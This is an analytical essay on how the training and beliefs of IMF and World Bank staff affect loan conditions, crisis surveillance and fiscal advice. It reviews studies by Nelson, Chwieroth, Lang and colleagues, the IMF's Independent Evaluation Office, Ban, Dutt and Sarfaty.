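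Conditions differ in how strictly they bind. In *Partisan Technocrats*, Copelovitch and Rickard (2021) distinguish prior actions, which a government must take before the Fund approves the loan, from performance criteria, which it must meet to keep receiving installments. A limit on government debt is a typical performance criterion. Missing a benchmark or an indicative target does not automatically stop the money. The number of conditions also varies widely. South Korea's 1983 loan had three, and Ukraine's 1997 loan had 58.

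When a country misses a binding condition, the Fund can grant a waiver so that the country can keep drawing on the loan. Researchers who count only conditions therefore miss some of the Fund's leniency. A long list of conditions with generous waivers may be easier on a government than a short list that the Fund enforces.

### Better terms for like-minded governments

Nelson (2014), in *Playing Favorites*, argued that the IMF gives better terms to governments whose top economic officials think like its own staff. He described the Fund's culture as "neoliberal" and assumed it stayed the same from 1980 to 2000, so that only the borrowers' beliefs varied. He expected better terms when the average belief in a government's economic team was closer to the average belief at the Fund.

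Suppose a scale of faith in markets runs from 0 to 10 and the IMF is at 9. A finance minister at 3 and a central bank governor at 5 average 4, which is 5 points from the IMF. If the government replaces the minister with someone at 9, the average rises to 7 and the distance falls to 2. Nelson's theory predicts that the country's next loan will have better terms, even if its economy is no healthier.

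Nelson used biographical details of more than 2,000 policymakers in ninety developing countries to infer their beliefs and calculate what proportion of each government's top economic officials were neoliberals. He compared this proportion with the terms of 486 IMF programs. Where the proportion was higher, programs had fewer conditions, loans were larger relative to the borrower's size, and the Fund enforced its conditions less rigorously, which he measured by its use of waivers.

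Nelson looked at three outcomes: the number of conditions, the size of the loan and the granting of waivers. This helps because the most obvious explanations that don't involve bias fit some of these outcomes better than others. A neoliberal government may already have sold its state companies and cut its tariffs, leaving the IMF less to ask for. That would explain a short list of conditions but not a large loan, which might instead reflect a better chance of repayment. Waivers are harder to explain in either way, although a government that sincerely tried to meet a target and missed it because of a bad harvest has a good claim to one.

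It is harder to tell whether this is favoritism. Staff who trust officials who share the Fund's beliefs are using relevant information if those officials carry out its programs more faithfully. If the officials only sound more convincing, the staff are making a mistake encouraged by the education they share with them. Nelson calls the lending systematically biased, but like-minded governments would get better terms in either case.

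### Larger loans, but not fewer conditions

Chwieroth allowed the IMF's own beliefs to vary between area departments and over time, whereas Nelson had assumed they were constant. He recorded whether each of 287 area department staff and 1,173 heads of government, finance ministers and central bank heads had a master's degree or doctorate in economics from an American or British university. Before the 1980s, fewer than a tenth of the officials in the sample had such a degree. James Boughton, the IMF's official historian, called it a "silent revolution" when people with backgrounds like those of Fund staff began to fill the top economic posts in developing countries.

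The study covers 143 loans to 29 countries from 1975 to 1998, but its main estimates of loan size come from the 100 loans made after 1982. On average, about 49 percent of the staff in an IMF area department had American or British economics degrees. In a department with that share, one more official with such a degree on the borrower's side was associated with a loan about 22 percent larger. The increase was about 60 percent where 61 percent of the staff had these degrees, and Chwieroth found no clear effect where only 37 percent did.

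He attributed this partly to career incentives. IMF staff told him that promotion depended on negotiating large programs that succeeded, although this was not a formal rule, and an official who shared their views looked like a safer partner. Staff sometimes sought out such officials. When Chile's economy collapsed in the early 1980s, its government replaced a group of technocrats from the University of Chicago with nationalist businessmen, and the new finance minister, Luis Escobar Cerda, raised tariffs and stimulated the economy. The IMF suspended formal talks, but its staff held informal discussions with Hernán Büchi, who supervised the country's banks and had studied economics at Columbia. Büchi became finance minister in 1985, and those discussions formed the basis of a $750 million program. However, staff objected to Escobar Cerda's policies and would probably have welcomed a successor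 who reversed them, regardless of where he had studied.

Chwieroth's later article on conditions, *Professional Ties that Bind*, applied the same approach to 81 loans to 22 countries from 1983 to 1998. He counted the performance criteria in each program when the Board approved it, which averaged about six and ranged from none to 14. He then estimated how this number varied with the share of an area department's staff who had American or British economics degrees. If none of the borrower's three top officials had such a degree, a rise of about 8.5 percentage points in the staff's share was associated with 2.2 more performance criteria. With one such official the increase was 0.6, and with two or three it was close to zero.

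He concluded that staff impose more conditions on governments they doubt but don't impose fewer on governments they trust. In Argentina in 1984, one of his examples, none of the three top officials had American or British economics training, compared with 53 percent of the IMF staff responsible for the region. Staff doubted the government's commitment and set ten performance criteria, and the program failed. His example of strong ties is Indonesia in 1997, where two of the three officials and 60 percent of the staff had this training. But Indonesia also received ten performance criteria, because some of its officials worked with the IMF to design a loan that would bind opponents of reform inside their own government.

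These examples are less persuasive than they appear, because the two loans had the same number of binding conditions. Chwieroth calls Argentina's loan strict because it had more conditions than the average borrower's, but he calls Indonesia's ordinary because it resembled other loans made during the Asian crisis. Indonesia's loan was also strict by the standard he applies to Argentina's.

### Why the findings on conditions conflict

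Nelson and Chwieroth agree that like-minded governments get larger loans, but they disagree about whether those loans also come with fewer conditions.

Chwieroth's explanation is that staff worry about the next government as well as the current one. Economists call a plan "time-inconsistent" if it looks best in advance but becomes tempting to abandon later. A reforming finance minister may sincerely promise to limit spending and then face an election, or lose the job to someone who never made the promise. Leaving out a condition would give that successor more freedom. A larger loan does not have this drawback, because any government that breaks the agreement has more money to lose. The minister may also want strict conditions, to be able to tell cabinet colleagues that the IMF insists on them.

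That is plausible, but Chwieroth's sample may have been too small to detect leniency. His main model uses only 74 loans in 20 countries, with 17 control variables and a separate baseline for each country. His argument depends on the interaction between the training of staff and of borrowing officials, which is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. Nelson studied about six times as many programs, probably across a wider range of borrowers, since Chwieroth left out the IMF's low-interest lending to the poorest countries.

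Nelson tried to identify neoliberals, while Chwieroth counted everyone with an American or British graduate degree in economics. A left-wing economist with a Cambridge doctorate would count as like-minded in Chwieroth's data but presumably not in Nelson's. If Fund staff respond more to officials' views than to their degrees, Chwieroth's measure would understate how lenient staff are toward officials who share their views.

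Finally, they made different comparisons. Nelson estimated how conditions change as more of a government's officials share the Fund's beliefs. Chwieroth's figures of 2.2 and 0.6 describe a change in the IMF's staff. His published coefficients can also be used to make Nelson's comparison. If S is the percentage of staff with American or British economics degrees, each extra percentage point on the government's side changes the logarithm of the number of conditions by

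0.0202 − 0.000338 × S

With S at 50, close to the average, the result is +0.0033. A country with two such officials out of three would then get roughly a quarter more binding conditions than with none. The result turns negative only when S passes about 60. This estimate is probably very imprecise, but it points in the opposite direction from Nelson's finding. It also complicates Chwieroth's conclusion, because his results support the claim that departments with more American and British economists were stricter with governments that had none, but don't show that governments with weak ties got more conditions than governments with strong ones within an average department.

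The IMF probably does set more lenient conditions for governments with such officials, because Nelson found this in the larger sample. Both researchers found the same result on loan size, so that evidence is firmer. Neither finding shows that the officials' education caused the better terms, since a government may appoint people with that education to impress its lenders. Chwieroth suggests that Greece did something like this in November 2011, when Lucas Papademos became prime minister.

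### Treating mission chiefs like judges

Lang and colleagues compared individual mission chiefs instead of governments or whole departments. They matched 835 mission chiefs to IMF programs from 1980 to 2016 and hand-coded the text of 15,790 conditions for whether each one limited public spending, raised taxes or expanded the role of markets. They considered individual differences hard to find at the Fund. Its guidelines require uniform treatment of members, and close observers have compared its rigid decision-making to that of the Catholic Church.

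Their method comes from research on criminal courts. One long sentence tells a researcher little about a judge, because the crime may have been serious. If the same judge hears many cases and sentences are consistently longer than the crimes would predict, the judge is probably severe. Mission chiefs also handle a series of cases, since they move from country to country. Lang and colleagues start from a model of this form:

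log(conditions) = country effect + year effect + economic circumstances + mission chief effect + error

The country effect accounts for some countries always getting more conditions than others, and the year effect accounts for changes that affect all borrowers at once. The mission chief effect measures how far an official's programs depart from what the rest of the model predicts. Adding it raised the share of variation the model explains from 44 to 61 percent. That increase exaggerates the importance of mission chiefs, because adding so many variables to about 1,100 observations would improve the fit considerably even if the officials made no difference.

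A better test leaves out one country at a time. One mission chief in the data handled Jamaica from 1984 to 1986, Chile from 1988 to 1990 and Argentina from 1993 to 1995. To study the Argentine program, Lang and colleagues estimate the official's strictness from Jamaica and Chile alone. If both countries had more conditions than the model predicted, the official counts as strict, and the researchers can check whether Argentina also had more than expected. Because the measure excludes Argentina, an unusually severe crisis there can't make the official look strict. They repeat this for every other country, using the 198 mission chiefs who led at least three missions.

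Officials who were stricter in other countries were also stricter in the country left out. A mission chief one standard deviation stricter than average set 6 to 7 percent more conditions, or about two extra in a typical program. Programs under such a chief also covered slightly more policy areas, about 0.25 more than the average of six.

Mission chiefs' records elsewhere predicted the number of conditions on taxes and budgets, privatization, and labor markets and social policy, subjects on which economists' political differences are more likely to matter. Their records did not predict the number of conditions on debt, banks and finance, or trade and exchange rates.

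In Bolivia, for example, an economist educated at Yale negotiated the 1998 program, which contained no market-oriented conditions. The next year a mission chief from the University of Chicago took over and introduced conditions on privatizing state companies, including a smelter and oil refineries. The same official later handled Peru, which had IMF programs in 19 years but market-oriented conditions in only three of them, two of which were under this mission chief.

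Something similar happened in Haiti. A mission chief who took over in 2007 added five privatization conditions to a program that had none, covering the port, an industrial park, the telephone company and a state bank. After that official left, the number fell to one in 2008 and zero in 2009. In both countries the conditions changed when the mission chief did, although a few selected cases can't rule out that the governments happened to be ready to privatize then.

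Calling these differences ideological is an inference. Lang and colleagues classed mission chiefs as left- or right-leaning by the conditions they set in other countries, without asking them what they believed. A mission chief who had spent years working on tax administration might add tax conditions everywhere because of that expertise, with no particular view about the size of government.

### Saltwater and freshwater universities

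Lang and colleagues then compared mission chiefs by where they had studied. Economists call some American departments, such as Harvard's, "saltwater" because they are near the coasts, and others, such as Chicago's, "freshwater" because they are near the Great Lakes. When most of these officials were students, saltwater departments tended to teach that governments should actively manage the economy, while freshwater departments were more skeptical of intervention. The study compared both groups with mission chiefs from all other universities.

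The table puts these comparisons beside the results of the leave-one-country-out test. The percentages are approximate conversions of the published coefficients.

| Type of condition | Mission chief one standard deviation above average on this type elsewhere | Saltwater graduates, compared with other universities | Freshwater graduates, compared with other universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limits | No difference | 13% fewer | 6% fewer (not significant) |
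| Tax increases | 13% more | 3% fewer (not significant) | 4% more (not significant) |
| Market-oriented | 5% more | 10% fewer | 1% fewer (not significant) |

Saltwater graduates set fewer spending limits and fewer market-oriented conditions than the reference group. Freshwater graduates did not differ significantly from the reference group on any measure. Harvard graduates differed most, setting about 25 percent fewer spending limits than the reference group. Most critics of the IMF would not expect these results, which make the Bolivian example somewhat misleading. The mission chief from Chicago was keen on privatization, but Chicago graduates in general set about as many market-oriented conditions as officials from other universities.

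Lang and colleagues suggest that freshwater economics may already have been close to the Fund's normal approach. In that case, an official trained at Chicago would have had little to change, and only officials with a different outlook would stand out.

The results for spending limits are harder to reconcile. A mission chief's record elsewhere did not predict how many a program would include, yet saltwater graduates set noticeably fewer. Lang and colleagues explain the null result by noting that spending limits are standard, appearing in more than three-quarters of programs, so mission chiefs have less room to choose. But that should have constrained saltwater graduates too. The university comparison uses a simpler model, so the two sets of estimates need not match. The finding about market-oriented conditions is more convincing because individual mission chiefs also differed consistently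 in their use of them.

Lang and colleagues warn that a selection effect could explain the university result, since students who distrust free markets may avoid Chicago. They use the university only as an indicator of an official's outlook.

Lang and colleagues found no statistically significant change in mission chiefs' leanings over their careers, though there was some sign of one in the raw data. They also did not find that senior mission chiefs influenced conditions significantly more than junior ones. A reasonable reading is that socialization at the IMF does little to reduce these differences, but the test covers only people who had already become mission chiefs. The Fund could have done most of its socializing earlier, or promoted people who needed little of it.

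### Differences within one profession

IMF mission chiefs are about as homogeneous as any group of staff at an international organization. Most IMF staff have economics degrees, often from American universities, and work in a hierarchy that discourages improvisation. If mission chiefs still differ in ways that change what a borrower must do, professional homogeneity is a matter of degree. Two secretariats staffed entirely by economists could give different advice if one recruited mostly from Harvard and the other mostly from Chicago.

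However, the judge method can't measure the influence of what all mission chiefs have in common. If every one of them had learned in graduate school that a country in crisis must cut spending, every program would contain spending limits, and the estimated differences between officials would be zero. Strict instructions from management would produce the same result. The absence of differences on debt, finance and trade may therefore reflect a doctrine that all mission chiefs follow. Testing this would require comparing economists with mission chiefs from another profession, and the IMF has too few of those.

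The method also assumes that the Fund does not send its strictest officials to countries that are about to need strict programs. If it did, the officials would look responsible for conditions that the countries would have received anyway. Lang and colleagues checked whether a country's economic and political situation predicted the leaning of its next mission chief and found that it did not. They also thought managers were unlikely to know candidates' leanings in detail.

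Clark, Dolan and Hanson (2025), in *Individuals in Institutions*, collected the backgrounds of 431 IMF resident representatives, who live in the countries they work with, and 3,643 World Bank project leaders. At both organizations, people with advanced degrees from elite economics departments were more likely to go to richer countries. Clark and colleagues argue that managers send prestigious staff to economically important members to win their cooperation. They expect officials in those countries to see a degree from a famous university as a sign of competence and good connections.

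This weakens the assumption that assignment is unrelated to background, but it probably doesn't explain the university result. Resident representatives are not mission chiefs, and the model used by Lang and colleagues already accounts for lasting differences between countries, which would include most differences in wealth. Clark and colleagues' list of elite departments includes both Chicago and Harvard. If prestige explained the result, graduates of both should differ from the reference group in the same way, but only Harvard graduates differ from it.

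### American influence

The United States is the IMF's largest shareholder, and much research finds that the IMF treats US allies better. Lang and colleagues expected mission chiefs to matter less when American interests were at stake. They split borrowers in half by how often they voted with the United States in the UN General Assembly. In the half that voted with it less often, a one-standard-deviation increase in a mission chief's strictness was associated with about 12 percent more conditions, a statistically significant increase. In the other half, the estimated increase was about 7 percent and not statistically significant.

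Lang and colleagues conclude that the effect disappears for American allies, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. The coefficients for the two halves of the sample are 0.115 and 0.064, a difference of 0.051. If the halves are independent, the published standard errors imply a standard error of about 0.054 for that difference. The difference could easily be due to chance, although it is in the direction the theory predicts.

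How often a country votes with the United States at the UN is a crude measure of its importance to American foreign policy. Chwieroth points out that Egypt and the Philippines were important to the United States but usually voted against it. In his analysis, neither UN votes nor lending by American banks significantly affected the number of conditions on IMF loans. He suggests that other large shareholders may resist special treatment for a country that matters mainly to the United States. American pressure could still work in particular cases, such as Egypt's, where US officials insisted on easier conditions over the objections of IMF staff.

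American financial interests had a much clearer effect on the size of loans. Chwieroth found that a one-standard-deviation increase in US banks' exposure to a country was associated with a loan about 41 percent larger, while UN votes made no difference. In extreme cases, American exposure mattered far more than shared training. His model predicts a loan of 675 percent of quota when that exposure is as high as it was in Mexico in 1995, and 260 percent when ties are as close as those between IMF staff and Indonesian officials in 1997.

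Staff could still sometimes refuse a loan that the United States supported. In 1988 Argentina sought support for a program that included wage and price controls, and the US Treasury secretary appealed directly to the IMF on its behalf. The Fund declined to lend, citing Argentina's failed programs and its unwillingness to commit to the IMF's policy goals. Chwieroth also identified 25 cases in which both the staff and the borrowing government had high proportions of American- or British-trained economists. American financial interests were intense in only four of these cases and American geopolitical interests in six, with two cases in both groups. Pressure from Washington therefore probably doesn't explain most of the larger loans to like-minded governments.

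### The managing director

The labor conditions in IMF loans also vary with who is running the Fund. Copelovitch and Rickard studied up to 197 loans to 63 countries between 1983 and 2012, counting conditions that affected wages, jobs, pensions and social benefits. They scored each managing director by the economic positions in his or her former party's manifesto. Loans agreed under left-leaning managing directors had fewer and less strict labor conditions, and this did not appear to depend on what the United States wanted.

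Greece is their clearest example. Its 2010 program, agreed under the Socialist Dominique Strauss-Kahn, had four labor conditions, none of them binding. The 2012 program, agreed under the conservative Christine Lagarde, had eleven, and labor conditions made up 41 percent of its binding conditions. But the IMF was lending alongside the European Commission and the European Central Bank, which favored more market-oriented policies than IMF staff did. Greece's first program had also failed to end the crisis, so a second might well have been tougher under any managing director.

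The larger sample has a similar weakness because it covers nearly 200 loans but only six managing directors. Anything else that changed when a new director arrived could be mistaken for the effect of ideology. Party membership is also an imperfect guide to a person's economic views. Michel Camdessus, a longtime member of the French Socialist Party, led the campaign to write free capital movement into the IMF's treaty. Copelovitch and Rickard are cautious about claiming that ideology caused the difference.

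A managing director can influence loan conditions without negotiating them, because department heads choose the country teams and staff who want promotion have reason to anticipate what management will accept. This could make mission chiefs under the same managing director more alike. But it can't easily explain the differences Lang and colleagues found, because their year effects remove any influence a managing director has on all borrowers at once.

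## The IMF before and after the 2008 financial crisis

Comparing IMF officials with each other can't reveal a mistake that nearly all of them make. The best-documented example comes from IMF surveillance before the 2008 financial crisis. Surveillance, which staff carry out alongside lending, means monitoring the world economy and the economies of individual members and warning governments about risks. Staff gave few clear warnings about the financial systems of the United States and Britain, where much of the trouble began.

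The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) covers surveillance from 2004 to 2007. The evaluators read public and confidential documents and interviewed IMF staff, Board members and national officials. They asked whether staff had noticed the weaknesses building up in the financial system and told governments about them, but did not expect the Fund to have predicted the crisis.

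### What the staff missed

American lenders were relaxing their standards for mortgages and selling the loans to investors as securities, a practice called securitization. IMF staff believed that this spread the risk so widely that large banks would suffer little if borrowers defaulted. In April 2006, three months before American house prices peaked, staff noted the growth of unconventional mortgages in the Fund's main publications but expected limited harm to the financial sector, because default rates had been low. They did not analyze subprime loans, which go to borrowers with poor credit, in their reports on the United States until July 2007, by which time many specialist subprime lenders had failed.

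Staff also recommended the American and British approach to other countries. They thought German banks needed to innovate more and pointed out that Canada's cautious banks earned lower returns than American ones. Some of the obstacles to innovation they wanted removed later helped protect these countries from the crisis. Iceland's banking sector grew from about 100 percent of national income in 2003 to almost 1,000 percent, yet staff called the country's prospects "enviable" in their report for 2007. One Board member objected that Iceland was behaving like a hedge fund, borrowing abroad to buy foreign assets.

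The staff worried most that foreigners would stop financing America's trade deficit and the dollar would collapse. When the crisis came, investors instead bought dollars for safety. Staff had urged the US government to reduce its budget deficit as a remedy, and they continued to do so after an IMF department showed in 2006 that the country's external deficit had moved closely with household saving and hardly at all with the government's budget.

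Some people at the IMF saw the danger. In a speech in August 2005, its chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, warned that financial innovation might have made the world riskier and that a loss of confidence could freeze lending between banks. In 2006 a team of the Fund's financial experts outlined how losses on American mortgages might spread through banks in several countries. Neither warning changed the IMF's work program. The explanation the evaluators heard most often for the neglect of Rajan's speech was that staff considered markets stable and his scenario improbable. Some interviewees blamed rivalry over who should lead on financial issues.

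### Groupthink and other causes

The evaluators put much of the blame on groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for the tendency of cohesive, homogeneous groups not to challenge their basic assumptions. IMF staff assumed that market discipline would keep banks out of serious trouble and that rich countries rarely had financial crises.

Their methods made these assumptions hard to test. The Fund relied heavily on dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which simulate how households and firms respond to economic shocks while planning for the future. These models included money and asset markets in only the most basic way, so they were little use for studying how a fall in house prices might bring down a bank. Olivier Blanchard, who became the Fund's chief economist in 2008, admitted in 2009 that until recently he had thought financial intermediation relatively unimportant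 for economic fluctuations.

Departments also shared information poorly. The *Global Financial Stability Report*, the Fund's publication on financial markets, described many of the relevant risks, but almost half of the respondents in the departments responsible for individual countries said they seldom or never used it. Other departments usually commented on draft reports too late to change much.

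Finally, staff had reasons to keep quiet. Several senior officials said that strong dissent could "ruin one's career", and many thought there were limits to how far they could criticize the largest shareholders. The evaluators described this as self-censorship and did not consider direct political pressure a major cause. Staff reported no overt pressure from the United States to change their message, although some other large countries did press them to soften criticism. The evaluators also found "intellectual capture", meaning that staff deferred to central banks that had better data and many highly qualified economists.

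They acknowledged that their ranking of these causes was subjective. They also discarded unusual views from interviews unless they found other supporting evidence, which was slightly awkward for a study of groupthink.

### What the evaluation said about staff training

The evidence on staff background is limited. The evaluators described IMF staff as "a cohesive group of macroeconomists" but gave no figures on their degrees or universities, and did not compare the forecasts of staff with different training. They reported that macroeconomists undervalued the Fund's financial specialists and that the two groups sometimes clashed over methods. They recommended more professional diversity, meaning more financial experts, people who had worked in markets, and economists with policymaking experience. The first two groups could include non-economists, but the evaluators did not ask for lawyers,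 historians or sociologists.

The managing director, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, broadly accepted the recommendations, and the Executive Board supported widening the staff's educational backgrounds and skills. The staff were less convinced, and in a reply that the IMF (2011) published with the evaluation, they called groupthink "as much a description as an explanation". They argued that they had considered contrary views but had wrongly judged the mainstream evidence stronger. They agreed that the Fund should hire more financial experts, but denied that the crisis showed the need for them, because most financial experts of every background had missed it too. They added that the people the evaluators praised for foresight were mostly macroeconomists with doctorates from American or British universities.

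This is a good objection, but it slightly misdescribes the evaluators' list. The list includes Rajan and the economists Robert Shiller, Paul Krugman and Nouriel Roubini, but also Michael Burry, a hedge fund manager who had trained as a doctor, and the US derivatives regulator, which was led by a lawyer when it raised concerns in 1998. The evaluators also mention the FBI's 2004 warning of an "epidemic" of mortgage fraud.

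Counting the people who correctly predicted the crisis is a poor way to compare professions, because professions differ in size. If 10 out of 5,000 macroeconomists and 2 out of 200 financial lawyers had given a clear warning, most of those who gave one would be macroeconomists, but the lawyers would have been five times as likely to do so. A fair comparison would also count false alarms, since someone who predicts a crash every year will eventually be right.

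### Did other organizations do better?

Most central banks and commercial banks also failed to foresee the crisis. National officials almost unanimously told the evaluators that the Fund had not warned them sufficiently, but they admitted that they had been complacent too. The central banks' failure is weak evidence about training because they also employ many economists. It is equally consistent with economists sharing a blind spot and with the crisis being hard for anyone to foresee. The commercial banks' failure supports the staff's case better, because many of their traders and risk managers misjudged the danger despite coming from a wider range of backgrounds and having a great deal of money at stake.

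The best counterexample is the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, which serves central banks. In 2002 and 2003, its economists Claudio Borio, Philip Lowe and William White urged central banks to pay more attention to credit growth and asset prices. They were economists, like the IMF's staff, but had a different specialty. This suggests the IMF staff's narrow specialization within economics may have mattered more than their shared discipline, although a few researchers' papers can't show that the BIS as a whole did better.

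Comparing how the IMF treated emerging and rich countries is more informative. Since 2001 staff had run a "vulnerability exercise" to identify emerging economies at risk of a crisis. In September 2007 they rated the vulnerability of every emerging economy that later asked for an IMF program as medium or high. The Fund left rich countries out of the exercise, although senior staff and Board members had suggested including them. Some senior staff said it would have been uncomfortable to tell those governments they were on the list. Staff later built a version for rich countries and tested it on data from 2006. It rated the United States, Britain and Iceland as high-risk, but its designers already knew what had happened.

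The same unit of the IMF's European Department covered Ireland and Britain. Its staff warned Ireland about its banks' exposure to an overheated property market, while in Britain they discussed falling house prices mainly as a threat to consumer spending. A shared education can't explain why they were more alert in Ireland than in Britain. They may have been afraid to criticize Britain because it was a large shareholder, or they may have trusted its regulators more.

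The Fund's confidential briefings give some support to the second explanation, because they were nearly as optimistic as its public statements. If staff had been hiding their real views, they might have been franker in private. But they gave these briefings to the Executive Board, where the governments concerned have representatives, so they may have held back there too.

Professional homogeneity probably contributed to the failure, mostly by making it easy for macroeconomists to ignore the financial specialists the Fund already employed. The evaluation doesn't provide enough evidence to say how much it contributed.

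### A new view of government spending

The crisis also led the IMF to change its advice on government budgets. The Fund had traditionally advised governments to cut deficits and doubted that extra spending could rescue an economy from recession. On 29 December 2008, Blanchard, Fiscal Affairs Department head Carlo Cottarelli and two colleagues called for a large, lasting and internationally coordinated stimulus.

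Much of the argument that followed concerned the fiscal multiplier, the change in national income that results from each dollar of government spending or tax cuts. If a government reduces its deficit by 3 percent of national income, the economy shrinks by 1.5 percent with a multiplier of 0.5 and by 4.5 percent with a multiplier of 1.5. The larger loss may leave debt higher relative to the economy than expected. In October 2012 the Fund reported that its forecasts had assumed a multiplier of about 0.5, while the true figure since the crisis had been between 0.9 and 1.7. Its staff had therefore underestimated the damage from budget cuts.

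In *From Designers to Doctrinaires*, Ban (2015) traced this change through academic journals, IMF staff papers and the Fund's official reports. He attributed it to a growing split among academic economists and to new leaders who exploited that split. Blanchard, previously a professor at MIT, had found relatively high multipliers as early as 2001. He became chief economist in September 2008, and the call for stimulus came within four months, far too soon for new recruits to have changed the outlook of the staff as a whole.

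The new ideas also had to come in a form that other economists respected. Economists outside the mainstream had long argued that government spending could end a recession, but they had little effect on the Fund. In 2009, Jared Bernstein and Christina Romer, an adviser to Barack Obama, estimated a multiplier of about 1.5, meaning that each extra dollar of government spending would raise output by about $1.50. Critics dismissed their study partly because it did not use a DSGE model. Economists at Berkeley and Northwestern later found high multipliers using DSGE models, by setting interest rates at zero, as they were during the crisis. IMF staff then began to publish similar results. As with capital controls, a homogeneous staff accepted a new policy once mainstream economists had made the case for it.

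Ban (2015), in *Austerity Versus Stimulus?*, called the change in the Fund's fiscal advice a careful recalibration and not a paradigm shift. The Fund gave up the idea that cutting deficits would make economies grow, and recommended that most countries cut gradually. But its main fiscal goal was still to reassure the investors who buy government debt, and it recommended stimulus only for countries that those investors trusted. In 2016 Maurice Obstfeld, Blanchard's successor as the IMF's chief economist, likewise denied in the IMF Survey's *Evolution Not Revolution* that an article by IMF economists criticizing neoliberalism signalled a major change in the Fund's approach.

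Advice to individual countries changed less than the research. Ban coded 20 country reports from October 2011 to October 2012 and found that staff supported expansion in Germany and Sweden but rapid cuts in Ireland and Hungary. In the reports that followed the new estimate of the multiplier, he found that staff advised the Netherlands to postpone some of its cuts but still praised early cuts in several countries, including Portugal, Bulgaria and Romania.

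Government pressure doesn't explain the new research very well. G20 leaders supported stimulus in 2008 and 2009 but had turned to cutting deficits by 2010, when IMF reports were warning against withdrawing support abruptly. An article from the Political Economy Research Centre at Goldsmiths, University of London, also describes the Fund's Keynesian ideas as outside the normal thinking of most rich countries' governments.

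Political pressure better explains the terms of loans in the euro area. The Fund sided with European governments on austerity for the weaker economies, although it wanted the stronger ones to spend more. A later IEO evaluation found excessive political intervention in these programs, according to a paper from the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank. Christine Lagarde, then managing director, disputed this.

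### The IMF and the European Central Bank

The European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the euro area, also employs many economists, but it took a harder line on government deficits than the IMF. To find out which experts each organization used to support its position, Ban and Bryan Patenaude identified 569 economists whose work the IMF or the ECB cited on fiscal policy in their main reports from 2008 to 2013. They classified each economist's cited views as orthodox (favoring prompt spending cuts), revisionist (favoring stimulus or gradual cuts) or mixed, and collected career histories from LinkedIn and institutional websites.

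They first mapped the institutions where these economists worked. The IMF's revisionist arguments and the ECB's orthodox ones each came largely from the organization's own staff. Economists from leading American universities were on both sides. In the IMF's citations, Berkeley and Northwestern economists were all revisionist, Yale's were all orthodox, and Harvard's were divided. In the ECB's citations, Harvard's were all orthodox. Each organization apparently cited Harvard economists whose views suited it, so the universities it cites are a poor guide to its doctrine.

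Ban and Patenaude then estimated how much each career feature multiplied the odds that an economist was revisionist, with other features held constant. In the table, a figure above 1 means that economists with that feature were more likely to be revisionist.

| Career feature | All 569 economists | Cited by the IMF | Cited by the ECB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined the IMF after 2008 | 2.0 | 1.6 (not significant) | 4.2 |
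| Each additional year at the IMF | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Ever worked at a central bank | 0.57 | 1.0 (not significant) | 0.07 |
| Ever worked in academia | 0.88 (not significant) | 0.88 (not significant) | 0.27 |

Among economists cited by the IMF, each additional year at the Fund was associated with about 10 percent lower odds of being revisionist. If that rate is constant, someone with ten more years there would have about a third of the odds (0.90 to the power of 10 is about 0.35). The figure for people who joined after 2008 is less reliable because it is significant only at the 10 percent level, the weakest level used. Ban and Patenaude reported 102 estimates, so about ten would reach that level by chance. Because 35 did, chance can't explain the overall pattern, but it could explain some of the weaker results.

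The finding about years at the IMF suggests socialization, but revisionists may have been more likely to leave, and long-serving economists graduated earlier, when fewer academics believed in stimulus. The new managers may also have hired people who agreed with them. Lang and colleagues found no significant change in mission chiefs' leanings, which is also some evidence against socialization.

The study is even less informative about training, because Ban and Patenaude lacked the data to include economists' academic backgrounds in their model. They also studied the people each organization cited, many of whom never worked for either organization. Drafters usually cite people who support their report's argument, so the results are better evidence of where each organization found support than of what its staff believed.

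The IMF and the ECB both employed economists who used similar models, but the two organizations drew opposite lessons from the same recession. The ECB's legal mandate gives priority to stable prices, and its governing treaty forbids it to finance governments directly. These rules gave its staff institutional reasons, which the IMF's staff lacked, to worry about deficits.

### Where IMF economists trained

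The most recent figures on IMF economists' education come from *Mapping Elite Academic Economics Networks in the International Monetary Fund* (Dutt 2026), a May 2026 presentation of very preliminary results. Devika Dutt, an economist at King's College London, is collecting the names of people who have contributed to IMF reports since 1993 and searching for their degrees online. She aims to find out whether particular academic traditions lie behind the Fund's policy positions.

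Of the first 331 contributors she searched for, 187 had doctorates, and she found no educational information for 91, so between 56 and 84 percent had doctorates. Of the 187, 59 percent earned their doctorates in the United States and 16 percent in Britain. One had a doctorate from Brazil, and none had one from Africa, China or India. The five leading economics departments appeared less often than she had expected.

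Contributors' earlier degrees came from a much wider range of places. Dutt counted 225 of them, from 36 countries and territories, including Egypt, Pakistan and the Philippines. Where she knew the country, 57 percent were American or British, compared with 75 percent of the doctorates. Some IMF economists evidently studied elsewhere before taking their doctorates in the United States or Britain.

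These figures describe report contributors over three decades, so they may not match the current staff. Dutt has been working through the names alphabetically, which could overrepresent some nationalities, and people with doctorates may be easier to find online. Her published tables also don't separate economics doctorates from those in other subjects.

The IMF's diversity targets concern women and people from underrepresented regions, and neither category indicates training.

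## Economists, lawyers and social scientists at the World Bank

The World Bank has a more varied staff than the IMF. It lends for roads, schools, dams and government reform, so it employs engineers, lawyers, health specialists and anthropologists as well as economists. In a survey reported in *Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri 2019), only 24 percent of the Bank staff who replied had taken their highest degree in economics. That probably understates economists' presence a little, since degrees in finance or public policy also involve a good deal of economics. Any influence economists have over what counts as a good argument at the Bank therefore doesn't come from outnumbering the rest of the staff.

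### Why the Bank had no human rights policy

In *Why Culture Matters in International Institutions*, the legal scholar Galit Sarfaty asked why the Bank had not adopted a human rights policy despite two decades of internal and external pressure. After four years of ethnographic fieldwork there, she concluded that legal and political limits only partly explained this. The Bank's incentives also discouraged staff from taking up human rights, and its professions disagreed about the subject, especially the lawyers and economists, who defined human rights differently.

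Suppose a dam would force 2,000 people to move and raise the incomes of 200,000 others. A human rights lawyer would typically ask whether the government had consulted the 2,000 and whether they could challenge the decision in court. The lawyer would see both as obligations the government owes to each of them, however much others benefit. An economist would be more likely to ask how much the dam would add to total income, what fair compensation would cost, and whether consultation makes such projects work better. The economist may also recommend consultation, but only because its benefits seem to exceed its costs.

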